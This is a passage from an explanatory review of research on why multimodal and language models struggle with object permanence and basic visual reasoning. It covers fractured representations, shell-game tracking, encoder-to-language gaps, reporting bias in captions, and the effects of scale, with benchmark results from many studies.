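Knowledge can also be hard to combine because a network has learned the same thing several times. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A concept is fractured if the network has separate mechanisms for it in different contexts when one would do. It is entangled if changing it also changes unrelated things, as when adjusting the hair color in a generated picture alters the leaves in the background.

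Two tiny networks can illustrate fracture. The first multiplies a number's absolute value by 2, so it gives 2 for both 1 and −1. The second does the same with separate weights for positive and negative numbers, both equal to 2, so its outputs are identical. Suppose both networks are then trained to output 3 when the input is 1. The first network's only weight becomes 3, so it also gives 3 for −1. In the second, only the weight for positive numbers changes, so it still gives 2 for −1. Although neither of its weights is diffuse, the second network fails to generalize because it has two copies of the rule and training updated only one.

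The main evidence from Kumar and colleagues comes from a picture of a skull on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network draws each image by converting each pixel's coordinates into a color. Kumar and colleagues started with random weights in the skull network's architecture and trained it to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The resulting picture looked the same as the original.

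The networks' internal representations were very different. Left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer of the bred network and persisted, but it appeared only in the final layer of the trained network. Changing a single weight in the bred network could make the skull wink or open its mouth wider, while changing one in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

One objection is that the trained network might represent symmetry along directions that combine many units, so looking at one unit at a time would miss it. The physics probes in V-JEPA 2 show that this can happen. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined the main directions in the activations and moved the weights in random directions. The trained network's skull image still lost its structure, while the bred network's still changed in orderly ways.

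A more serious objection is that training did not require the network to learn symmetry. Its training data included the color of every pixel, so it could draw both sides correctly without using the fact that they matched. A more informative test would hide most of one side during training and check whether the network could fill it in. Similarly, the orbit models that were given a long stretch of the curve had little need for the law of gravity.

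*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that, in the same kind of networks, gradient descent finds solutions that reuse their parts, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. That would make fracture a common but not inevitable result of gradient descent.

### Does fracture affect language models?

Kumar and colleagues draw some of their evidence from the answers of older language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. It seems to have added different kinds of things in different ways. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned a single method of addition, or it may have more fragments that cover more cases. It is impossible to tell which from the answers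 alone.

They also found that GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but not the words in those positions in a sentence. In all three replies about the sentence, it also changed the second word, "am". A competing cue explains this more simply than fracture does. A list of numbers has no grammar, but replacing "I" with "You" in the sentence makes "am" ungrammatical. The model's strong grasp of grammar therefore worked against the instruction, much as the lit stove outweighs the location of the soup.

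Superposition on its own is poor evidence that a model's concepts are fractured. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fracture and entanglement, but a network that represented each concept only once could still have overlapping directions, because it has more features than dimensions.

Fracture and dispersal lead to different predictions about object permanence. If the concept is fractured, a model should use it well in familiar settings, such as a child looking for a toy, and fail in unfamiliar ones. If the concept is too diffuse to retrieve, a familiar setting should help much less. Kumar and colleagues also expect fracture to be worst where training data are scarce, whereas Luo and colleagues expect difficulty with concepts that appear almost everywhere. The skull is closer to Luo and colleagues' case, because its symmetry is spread across the whole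 image and can't be seen in any single pixel.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning is an important cause. Among the skull image's ancestors, symmetry appeared well before anything that looked like a skull, so later images could build on it. A language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Its arithmetic is not yet reliable when calculus first appears in training, so it may develop separate shortcuts for the arithmetic that calculus requires. Luo and colleagues similarly argue that models have no foundation for abstract material, but Kumar and colleagues add a mechanism by which the missing foundation would affect the network's representations.

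### Making representations more regular

If the arrangement of a network's knowledge affects how well it generalizes, changing the arrangement should change how well it generalizes. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are UFOs Real?* using division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. Small transformers usually memorize the training problems quickly and learn to solve new ones only much later, a pattern known as grokking. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, shortens the delay. Even with it, one transformer that had memorized its training problems in under 1,000 steps needed about 79,000 to solve new ones.

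Sheppard and colleagues added a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the transformer's activations. The transformer then trains both to solve the problems and to keep its activations easy to compress. Activations that follow a regular pattern are easier to compress than a patchwork of special cases, so the compression goal should discourage fracture.

When both versions used weight decay, this addition let the median transformer learn to solve new problems in about one twelfth as many steps. Without weight decay, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. These figures don't include the work of training the second network. When Sheppard and colleagues applied the method to a butterfly from Picbreeder, the trained network's internal patterns followed the butterfly's structure more closely. Two members of the team, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull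 study.

This experiment comes close to testing the access claim, because it changes how a network represents a rule while keeping the task the same. But it makes the activations more regular, which doesn't necessarily mean that the rule is stored in fewer weights, since a very regular pattern can involve every unit in a layer. The ordinary transformer also learned the rule eventually, so the experiment is evidence that a better arrangement of activations makes a rule easier to learn. It does not show whether such an arrangement would help a model use a rule it has already stored.

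## What else could explain failures with hidden objects?

A model can lose track of a hidden ball even if it has no trouble retrieving the idea that hidden objects still exist. It may run out of computation while following the ball, fail to use what it saw, or have learned from data that seldom required the idea. These explanations make different predictions from the dispersal hypothesis:

| Explanation | Where a model should fail | What should help |
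|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Whenever an object is hidden, even if nothing moves | A cue that calls up the concept |
| Too little step-by-step computation | When many changes happen in sequence | Writing down or carrying forward each intermediate position |
| Loss between seeing and answering | On pictures and videos, but not on the same problem in words | Training the language model to use its visual input |
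| Missing data | On whatever people seldom mention | Examples in which the concept affects the answer |

The explanations are compatible, and a single wrong answer about a cup may have several causes.

### From no swaps to one

The shell game is a useful test because researchers can vary the number of swaps while the ball stays hidden. Most of the models that Liu and Lee tested were nearly perfect with no swaps, where they should have failed if they couldn't retrieve object permanence. Those scores don't prove that the models have the concept. But the ball is hidden with or without swaps, so hiding it can't cause the steep drop after one swap or the fall to chance after a few more.

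The exceptions were Google's two Gemini 3 models, which did badly even with no swaps. When asked where the ball ended up, they often described a long series of swaps that never happened, but they were nearly perfect when asked where it started.

Easy videos can raise a model's score and mask its failures to track hidden objects. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the cup games in the Perception Test, a collection of real videos, but some of those videos have transparent or visibly different cups, and others have no swaps. It scored 31% on the 65 videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap.

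### Why swaps use up layers

Each swap changes the ball's position in a way that depends on where the ball already was:

pₜ = σₜ(pₜ₋₁),

where pₜ is the position after swap t and σₜ is the effect of that swap. Suppose the ball starts on the left. If the left and middle cups trade places, and then the middle and right cups do, the ball ends up on the right. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in the middle. A model therefore has to combine the swaps in order.

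A person can update a hidden object's position as each swap happens. As with questions that need two facts, a transformer that answers immediately has to do everything in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Updating the position one swap at a time would take at least one layer per swap. The network could save layers by combining neighboring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Eight swaps would take three rounds of this, and 1,000 would take about ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so this method would also run out of layers in a long enough game.

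Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, which is roughly the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can track these objects in a single pass for videos of every length. A model can get around this limit by thinking, which gives it more passes.

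The theorem doesn't explain the results on short games. Five swaps of three cups can be combined in just three rounds, and large models have dozens of layers. The models also failed with two cups, where the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Errors in perception explain these failures better. Liu and Lee read what the models wrote before answering and found that some described the shuffling only in general terms. Gemini-3-Pro reasoned correctly from one swap to the next, but it often listed different swaps from the ones in the video.

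### Writing the positions down

Liu and Lee addressed this by making a model write down the ball's path. They used Molmo2, an open model that can already list an object's coordinates every half second when told to track it, but that answers immediately, without tracking, when asked where a card is at the end of a video. They trained it on 300 short texts, each giving an invented path and then the right answer. The training used no video, took three minutes on one processor, and corrected the model only on the final answer. Accuracy rose from near chance to 91%.

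The improvement didn't carry over to real cup games. In *Ask About the Right Moment*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same trained model on 107 of them from the Perception Test, and it scored 32.7%, about chance. Among the newer commercial models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94% on Liu and Lee's cup games and 68.2% on the real ones, and GPT-6.1 scored 100% and 92.5%. GPT-6.1 did almost as well when Yang and colleagues mirrored the real videos, so it probably hadn't memorized the answers. Open models from eight families, including some that generate reasoning before answering, stayed around chance on Liu and Lee's games.

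Yang and colleagues also got open models to solve Liu and Lee's games without any training. The model only had to identify which cup hid the ball just after it disappeared. A separate program tracked that cup, and the model then answered from a written description of where the cup ended up. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the cup games from 28% to 100%. When the model was given the shuffled video alongside the description, its score fell to 38%, because it relied on its own reading of the video. So the model could identify where the ball was hidden but couldn't follow the cup. The description also stated that the ball was still under the tracked cup, so this doesn't test whether the model would have applied object permanence on its own.

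### Carrying the position forward

In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026), Ye, Xu and colleagues tested the computational explanation more directly by changing how a network processes a video. In an ordinary attention layer, later frames can use only what went into the layer for earlier frames. In their RecurrentVLM, later frames can also use what came out of it. A layer can therefore work out the ball's position after one swap and use it when processing the next. The number of updates grows with the video's length instead of being limited by the number of layers.

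They built RecurrentVLM from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, and trained an ordinary copy of the same model on the same kinds of video for comparison. The training games had at most eight swaps of cups or cards in video, or 30 swaps of shells shown in still images. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 10 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
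| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 30 | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, thinking | 84 | 78 | 99 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 96 | 34 | 98 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training | 100 | 37 | 92 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 |

Guessing would score 33%. RecurrentVLM gave its answer as a single token, with no thinking, and still scored 84% on games with 100 swaps.

Ye and colleagues used probes to look for the ball's position in the layers of both versions of Qwen. In the ordinary version, the first layer where a probe could find the ball moved one attention layer deeper for about every two swaps, and after about ten swaps a probe couldn't find it at any layer. In RecurrentVLM, a probe could find the ball after the fourth attention layer throughout all 100 swaps. To check whether RecurrentVLM used this information, they copied its stored results from one game into the middle of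 another, and 98% of its later answers switched to the ball's position in the first game.

Running the ordinary network's layers twice, which doubles its depth, didn't enable it to solve the long games. This supports the view that the network needs to carry a result forward in time, not just have more layers. However, the recurrent version was worse at remembering earlier events. It scored 70% on Perception Test questions about the order of events, compared with 78% for the ordinary version with similar training.

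This is strong evidence that step-by-step computation limits performance on long games. Both versions started from the same weights and learned from the same kinds of examples, so neither a lack of data nor a concept scattered in the original weights can explain the difference. Claude Opus 5.5's performance supports the same conclusion. If it could apply object permanence through five swaps of the cups, it presumably still had the concept at the sixteenth.

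But the ordinary version of Qwen also learned to play five-swap games perfectly without thinking, so it had enough layers all along and something else had stopped it from using them. The training signal may explain part of the difference. During training, Ye and colleagues told both versions where the ball was after every quarter-second of video. Without this information, RecurrentVLM stayed at chance. Liu and Lee had trained another Qwen model on 500 videos, telling it only the ball's final position, and it made no progress in 60 passes through the data.

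### Between seeing and answering

In most multimodal models, a vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these into input for the language model, which writes the answer. Even if the encoder represents everything the question requires, the language model might not use it.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the encoder's performance with that of the complete model on six visual tasks. One task marks a point in a photograph and asks which of four points in another photograph of the same scene matches it. To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues compared its numbers for the first point with its numbers for each of the four candidates and chose the most similar. To test the complete model, they asked it the question in words. They then repeated the question with a blank image. These are three of the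 results for models built on DINOv2, a widely used encoder, in percent:

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two objects is closer | 50 | 89 | 65 | 60 |
| Match a point across two views of a scene | 25 | 82 | 17 | 25 |
| Find the image with a different object | 25 or 33 | 60 | 32 | 31 |

The complete model did about as well without a picture as with one on the last task, and did worse with the picture on the matching task. Its choices among the answer letters were also similar either way, so it seems to have relied on the language model's biases.

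Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information disappeared. Comparing activations inside the language model still gave the right match through most of its layers, although for some tasks the signal dropped sharply in the last layer. Training up to ten extra inputs as a better prompt helped only a little. Training the language model usually helped more than training the encoder or the projector.

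One objection is that Fu and colleagues programmed the comparison between points into the encoder's test, whereas the complete model had to infer from the question that it should compare them. Some of the gap could therefore exist because the complete model couldn't do the comparison, even if the visual information was fully available.

Several studies from 2026 find a similar gap in other models:

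- Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used probes to check whether models that gave wrong answers had represented the relevant object and its color, material or shape. They estimate that failure to use this information accounts for 84.4% of the errors made by a LLaVA model and 70.0% of those made by a Qwen model. After allowing for mistakes by the probes, their lower limits are 77.5% and 61.0%.
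- *Sophon* (2026) reports that probes could read spatial direction from five encoders with 83% to 85% accuracy, and that the information survived in the language model but did not reach the answer.
- *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looks at cases in which altering an image barely affected a model's output. A probe on the model's own encoder detected the alterations far more often than the answer changed, with a gap of 66 to 71 percentage points in all six models. Choosing cases where the output barely changed makes a large gap more likely, so this doesn't measure how common the problem is.

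This kind of loss resembles the access claim because the network contains information it doesn't use. However, the unused information is about one particular picture and is present in the activations while the model processes it, whereas the dispersal hypothesis is about a general principle stored in the weights. A simple probe can also read much of the visual information, so its being spread across many numbers doesn't explain why the model leaves it out of the answer.

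*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models compare things much better when those things have names, even when probes find enough visual information about the unnamed things too. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. This supports Luo and colleagues' observation that names make knowledge easier to use, but not their explanation, because the models already represented the unnamed shapes well enough.

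None of these studies tests hidden objects. If an encoder processes each frame separately, its output for a frame where a cup hides the ball contains no information about the ball, so a later part of the network has to retain that information from an earlier frame. Better use of the encoder's output would help the model detect which cups moved, but it wouldn't by itself let the model keep track of the ball. The explanation also can't account for failures on text-only problems, which involve no images.

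### What people leave out

Reporting bias is the tendency to leave out the obvious, and it led Ivanova and colleagues to expect that social knowledge would be easier for models. The phrase "people murder" appears more often in English text than "people breathe", so a model that judged how common activities are by how often text mentions them would rate murder as more common than breathing. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) credits this observation to work by Gordon and Van Durme in 2013 and two later studies.

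Kamath and colleagues look for the same bias in the captions that multimodal models learn from. A person describing a photograph is more likely to write "a cat and a dog" than "a cat left of a dog", because the position seems irrelevant. Someone who sees a boy throwing a ball won't usually add that the ball will come down. The team searched LAION-2B, roughly two billion captions from the web, for words about position, number, time and negation, then checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions actually describe where one thing is relative to another, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

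They then tested whether more data overcomes the problem, using 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The versions differed in size and were trained on between 80 million and 2 billion images. On a test with four possible positions, such as a mug on or under a table, the standard English versions in their main results scored 26% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. More computation didn't reduce errors about position or time. It improved counting, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help with position either, presumably because speakers of those languages leave out the same things.

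Larger language models have done better. LLaVA-1.5 scored 38% on position with 7 billion parameters and 62% with 13 billion. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90%, but the companies don't publish their training data, so we can't tell whether size or better training examples explain the scores.

People can readily put the missing information into words when asked. Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, 2% of the captions contained a meaningful negation and 2% described something before or after the moment shown. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. The team also trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary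 examples raised it only to 50.7%.

### Scarce or everywhere?

Reporting bias implies that evidence for basic concepts is scarce, while the dispersal hypothesis assumes it is everywhere. The two can be reconciled, because text can constantly illustrate object permanence but seldom require a model to use it. After describing someone putting a key in a drawer, a writer will usually mention the drawer again when someone needs the key, so a model can often predict the text from nearby words.

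The explanations predict different results when useful examples become more common. If examples are missing, adding ordinary ones should steadily improve performance. If the concept is too scattered to retrieve, adding examples should do little unless they stand out from the rest. Kamath and colleagues' results fit the missing-data explanation better. Counting appears in about 1.7% of LAION captions, far more often than position, and OpenCLIP was also much further above chance on counting. But they compared only four skills, and the images and captions in the counting test also came from LAION.

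An experiment could train identical models on text about hidden objects, varying the number of examples and their salience independently. One model might be trained on 100,000 ordinary stories whose endings depend on a forgotten object in a box, and another on the same stories with a sentence drawing attention to object permanence. If both improved equally, salience would matter little, contrary to the argument in "Buried too deeply".

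### Learning from ordinary video

People leave out the obvious when they write, but a camera records a ball going behind the sofa and coming out again whether or not anyone would think it worth mentioning. If models fail with hidden objects because text omits such events, models trained on video should learn object permanence more easily.

Some support comes from V-JEPA, the predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 model whose activations Joseph and colleagues examined. V-JEPA is trained on natural videos to predict an abstract representation of the missing parts rather than their exact pixels. Researchers can test such a model somewhat as they test infants, by checking whether its predictions fit a possible event better than an impossible one. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA acquired an understanding of intuitive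 physics from this training, without being trained on the tests. The paper concludes that such understanding does not require built-in core knowledge, although V-JEPA was not accurate under all conditions.

V-JEPA's result is difficult for the dispersal hypothesis, which holds that a concept becomes scattered when the training data illustrates it constantly but never labels it. Natural video illustrates object permanence in just this way, yet it was enough for V-JEPA to show some grasp of physics. The hypothesis could still be defended, because V-JEPA only has to show higher prediction error for impossible events, which is a weaker demand than using the principle to answer a question.

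The tests may also have been too easy. *IntPhys 2* (2025) was built after models such as V-JEPA did so well on the original IntPhys test that it no longer distinguished between them. The original used simple scenes, while the new version has 1,416 photorealistic videos with moving shadows, more realistic ways of hiding objects, and cameras that sometimes move. When the camera moves, an object can disappear from view even though nothing in the scene has changed. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that video alone may not be enough to learn intuitive physics.

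Video from an infant's point of view is closer to what people learn from. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small multimodal model from scratch on recordings from cameras worn by three children between about 6 and 32 months old. The full collection is 478 hours long, and the training clips with caregivers' speech total 138 hours. The team then adapted tests from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of assessments for young children. In one test, a creature moves behind one of two screens, and the child has to tap the correct screen after a pause. In the adapted version, an object leaves the camera's view and the model has to choose where it went.

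With two options, where guessing gives 50%, the baby model scored 54.6%, GPT-5 95.1% and adults 98.2%. On a harder version, where guessing gives 12.5%, the baby model did better relative to chance, scoring 38.1% to GPT-4o's 29.3%. But it had the advantage of about 2,600 practice examples of this task, and a model can solve the task by storing which way the object was heading. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the baby model represents the object as still there.

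The baby model's weak score doesn't refute the missing-data explanation, since 138 hours is a tiny part of what a child sees in two years. The score does suggest that a modest amount of the right kind of experience isn't enough for this type of network. Infants can also move their heads and lift a cloth that hides an object, whereas the model only receives recordings.

### Training on hidden objects

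Zhang and colleagues wrote 150 programs to produce their 1.5 million training clips. Each program generates 10,000 versions of one situation, varying the colors, materials and lighting but keeping the physical problem the same. Ninety of the situations involve hidden objects, such as a ball rolling through a tunnel, a screen passing in front of a row of toys, or cups on a turntable. The other 60 involve solid objects that block, support or strike each other.

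Each clip has 120 frames. The model sees the first half and has to generate the second, which contains the crucial event. In one example, three cups sit on a turntable with a ball under the front one. The turntable rotates halfway, and the model has to show the ball under the cup that is now at the back. A commercial model, Seedance 2.5, rotated the turntable correctly but showed the ball under the cup that was now at the front. Zhang and colleagues' model showed the correct cup being lifted.

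Zhang and colleagues had twenty people make 361 blind comparisons between videos, then used the results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. Their model scored 1,680, and the next best of the models that continue a given clip scored 1,457. That gap means people would prefer the video from Zhang's model about 78% of the time. Zhang's model ranked first of fourteen when a moving screen hid stationary objects but eighth on collisions, so it seems to have learned some physical principles better than others. The rankings for individual types of situation are uncertain because some rest on as few as 36 comparisons.

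Two features of the design make it hard to judge how much the model learned from its training. Zhang and colleagues started from Cosmos3-Nano but didn't include it among the fourteen models, so there is no direct comparison before and after training. The 300 test questions also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips. The other models had never seen these situations, while Zhang and colleagues' model had trained on thousands of variations of each one. A fairer test would leave whole types of situation out of training, for example by training a model only on tunnels and screens and then testing it on cups.

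### Adding knowledge or exposing it

Training on clear examples should help a model whether it lacks a concept or has the concept but can't retrieve it, so even a perfect comparison of the model before and after training wouldn't show which was true. Researchers also need to know what the model could do before training and how much training it needed.

Molmo2 is the clearest case of training exposing an existing ability. It could track objects before Liu and Lee trained it, and 300 texts without video frames can't have taught it to see. Liu and Lee taught it to track first and then answer from the result. This doesn't support the dispersal hypothesis, because Molmo2's tracking ability wasn't too scattered to retrieve. The instruction "track" was enough to elicit it, but the model didn't use it when asked an ordinary question.

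Training seems to have added a new procedure to RecurrentVLM. The model's error on the shell games hardly changed for about 1,200 training steps, then fell to near zero over the next 300. Ye and colleagues found that during this period it learned to update its previous answer with the latest swap. The original model had no way to carry results forward like this, so the training can't merely have uncovered a finished procedure, although some components, such as recognizing a swap, may have existed already.

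Zhang and colleagues' training may have added the concept of object permanence to Cosmos3-Nano, or the model may already have had it. Researchers could probe the model before any special training to see whether its activations still represent a ball inside a tunnel. If they do, and changing them alters where the ball comes out, the concept was already present and in use. If a probe can find the ball but changing the activations has no effect, a small amount of training might be enough to connect that representation to the output. If no probe can find the ball until the model has seen hundreds of thousands of clips, the training probably added the concept. Testing a range of training amounts, from a hundred clips to the full 1.5 million, would show which explanation fits best.

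## Does scale alone close the gap?

The dispersal hypothesis also implies that making models larger, without changing anything else about them, will not let them retrieve basic concepts. Scores on basic visual tests rose steeply during 2026, but these gains don't show that scale alone is enough, because developers changed much more than the size of their models. One of the largest gains came in a model that had not grown.

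### What changes from one model to the next

A developer can make a model larger, train it on more data or more varied data, change the training method, or let the model compute for longer before it answers. Only more parameters and more data of the same kind count as scale alone. Training compute follows from those two. For an ordinary transformer with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the number of arithmetic operations is about

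C = 6ND.

If training compute is fixed, a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as much text. So when a larger model beats a smaller one, it matters whether the two were trained on the same text or with the same compute.

Successive commercial models usually differ in several of these ways at once. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had spent nine months improving its architecture, optimization and data curation. Meta said these changes let it match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If Muse Spark did better than Maverick at finding hidden objects, any of these changes could be the reason. Alibaba's Qwen team likewise lists a new architecture, a new way of training on text and images together, and much more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results)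 as improvements in Qwen3.5.

### What extra parameters buy

The benefit of size is clearest for facts. In a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A birth date within a given century is one of about 36,500 dates, so storing it takes roughly 15 bits (log₂ 36,500), the capacity of about eight parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 14 billion bits.

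The estimate comes from invented facts that each appeared about 1,000 times during training. When each fact appeared 100 times, the capacity was closer to one bit per parameter. Like the experiments on shrinking networks, the estimate concerns total capacity, so it can't test the storage claim, though it does explain why larger models store more facts. Factual knowledge tracks model size closely enough that researchers have used it to roughly estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models.

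A general principle takes far less room to store than many separate facts. A network that can hold billions of bits has room for the idea that hidden objects still exist, so extra capacity alone is unlikely to close the gap.

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. They found that the best split puts more into parameters for factual questions and more into data for writing code, which they used as a reasoning task. The difference remained after they adjusted for the mix of training data. Changing the mix of skills in the test used to choose a model's size could change the best number of parameters by nearly 50%.

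Larger models might also improve more at recalling facts than at reasoning because of how developers divide compute between parameters and training data. Suppose a developer has enough compute to train 5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens or 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The larger model may recall more facts but reason worse because it trains on half as many tokens. This could happen without any concept becoming scattered. However, writing code is very different from keeping track of a ball, so a division of compute that suits one may not suit the other. The best division for object permanence is unknown.

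### Children's tests across model sizes

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Nineteen of the models were open, with 256 million to 38 billion parameters, and three were commercial. The six tasks covered math, vocabulary, understanding sentences, other people's beliefs and emotions, completing visual patterns, and mental rotation, which involves picking which of two shapes is a turned copy of the original and not its mirror image.

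Larger models were generally more accurate, including within most families. But every model, even the commercial ones, stayed close to chance on mental rotation.

A flat line at chance does not prove that size will never help. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as models grew, and the bottom of such a curve is almost flat. Suppose the share of questions a model can solve is

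k = 1/(1 + e^(d − s)),

where d is the difficulty of the task and s, the model's skill, rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in size. If d − s is 4, the model can solve 1.8% of the questions, and after a tenfold increase it can solve 4.7%. With two options per question, its accuracy goes from 50.9% to 52.4%, which a small test would not distinguish from guessing. After three more tenfold increases, it would score 75%.

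The prompt also affects the comparison. In trials by Tan and colleagues, the vocabulary score of a model with 0.8 billion parameters ranged from 48.2% to 84.1% depending on the prompt. Instructions to reason step by step often lowered the scores of models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from better handling of instructions. The researchers also limited open models to 1,024 tokens of output, which may have cut off the reasoning of models that needed more.

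On math, sentences and questions about beliefs, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models answered more like more able children. So size seemed to act somewhat like age on these tasks. But the models also struggled with different things than children did. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models did better with solid ones. In math, children had trouble with multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting things in a picture. This fits the claim that models have advanced abilities without the simple ones that come first in people.

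### The same puzzles in four sizes

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on younger children's skills with 388 picture puzzles of 22 types. A model might have to follow a tangled line from an apple core to the right trash bin, find the missing piece of a pattern, or count the blocks in a stack. About two thirds of the questions have no answer options, so guessing helps little.

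In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7% on the full test, while sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. On a 20-question version, most of the models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 percentage points below six-year-olds. That gap is only four questions, and all the children came from one school, so the comparison with particular ages is approximate. The gap between models and adults on the full test is much more reliable.

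Chen and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, all with thinking turned on. These are the scores in percent:

| Parameters | All puzzles | Fine visual differences | Tracking lines and paths | Spatial perception | Visual patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| 8 billion | 13.1 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 32 billion | 17.4 | 21.1 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 27.5 |
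| 235 billion | 22.2 | 23.3 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| Adults | 94.1 | 92.3 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 97.8 |

The largest model has about 59 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only 7.6 points higher overall. Scores on patterns and fine differences roughly doubled, while scores on tracking and spatial perception rose by about 2 points. The skills closest to following an object through space improved least, so the weaker claim about scale is plausible for this family. CoreCognition's slopes showed a similar pattern in older models.

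Tracking and spatial scores fell by about 6 points as models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but the decline did not continue in the largest model. Several scores also varied by 2 points or more from run to run. The drop is therefore weak evidence that basic abilities become harder to retrieve in larger networks, especially as recall of stored facts improved with size in Gemma 3.

The best model in the table has 235 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 22 billion for each token, fewer than the 32-billion-parameter model uses. It is therefore the largest by total parameters but not by parameters used per token, and it is unclear which measure matters more here.

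The BabyVision puzzles closest to a test of object permanence involve counting the blocks in a stack when other blocks hide some of them. BabyVision has no moving objects that disappear from view, so this is not the usual test. Adults got all of these puzzles right. The four Qwen models scored between 7.6% and 12.1%, with no steady increase, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models fail because they represent hidden objects and depth poorly. A model could also fail because it miscounts the visible blocks.

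### More data or more varied data?

Size might help more if the training data include examples of how familiar things combine. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Redhardt, Akram and Schug report that ordinary networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar parts as both the networks and their training data grew. This held for several ways of presenting the tasks, as long as training covered enough of the possible tasks.

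They also prove that the number of neurons needed can grow in proportion to the number of parts, even though the number of combinations grows much faster. For instance, going from 20 parts to 40 raises the number of possible three-part combinations from 1,140 to 9,880, but a network that reuses the parts would need only about twice as many neurons. When the networks succeeded, a weighted sum of their activations was enough to identify the parts of each task.

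This is the best evidence against the idea that larger distributed networks are inherently worse at using what they have learned. But the tasks were artificial and had a clear set of parts, and the proof covers what a network can represent, which does not guarantee that the network will learn it in training.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh varied the amount and the diversity of image data separately. Generalization to new combinations of concepts depended on diversity, and adding data without adding diversity was not enough. Training on more combinations brought the networks closer to representing each concept as a separate part that could be added to the others. Existing vision models such as DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly.

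The variety of examples matters, not only their number. Suppose stories mention 10 objects and 10 hiding places, which makes 100 combinations. If each object only ever appears in its own place, the network can't learn from even a million stories which part of a scene's pattern comes from the object and which from the place. Now suppose the ball appears in all 10 places and the other nine objects appear only in the box. The stories cover just 19 combinations, but a network that adds a pattern for the object to a pattern for the place can work out the other 81, just as it could represent a cat in a box without having read about one.

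The two papers are compatible, because the networks in the first generalized only when their training covered enough of the tasks. More ordinary text helps if it adds new combinations, as it often does at first, but helps much less if it repeats familiar ones. For object permanence, this suggests that a thousand kinds of situation in which a hidden object matters would teach a model more than many thousands of stories about keys in drawers. It is also consistent with OpenCLIP's failure to learn about position from two billion captions, which hardly ever mentioned it.

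### How BabyVision scores rose in 2026

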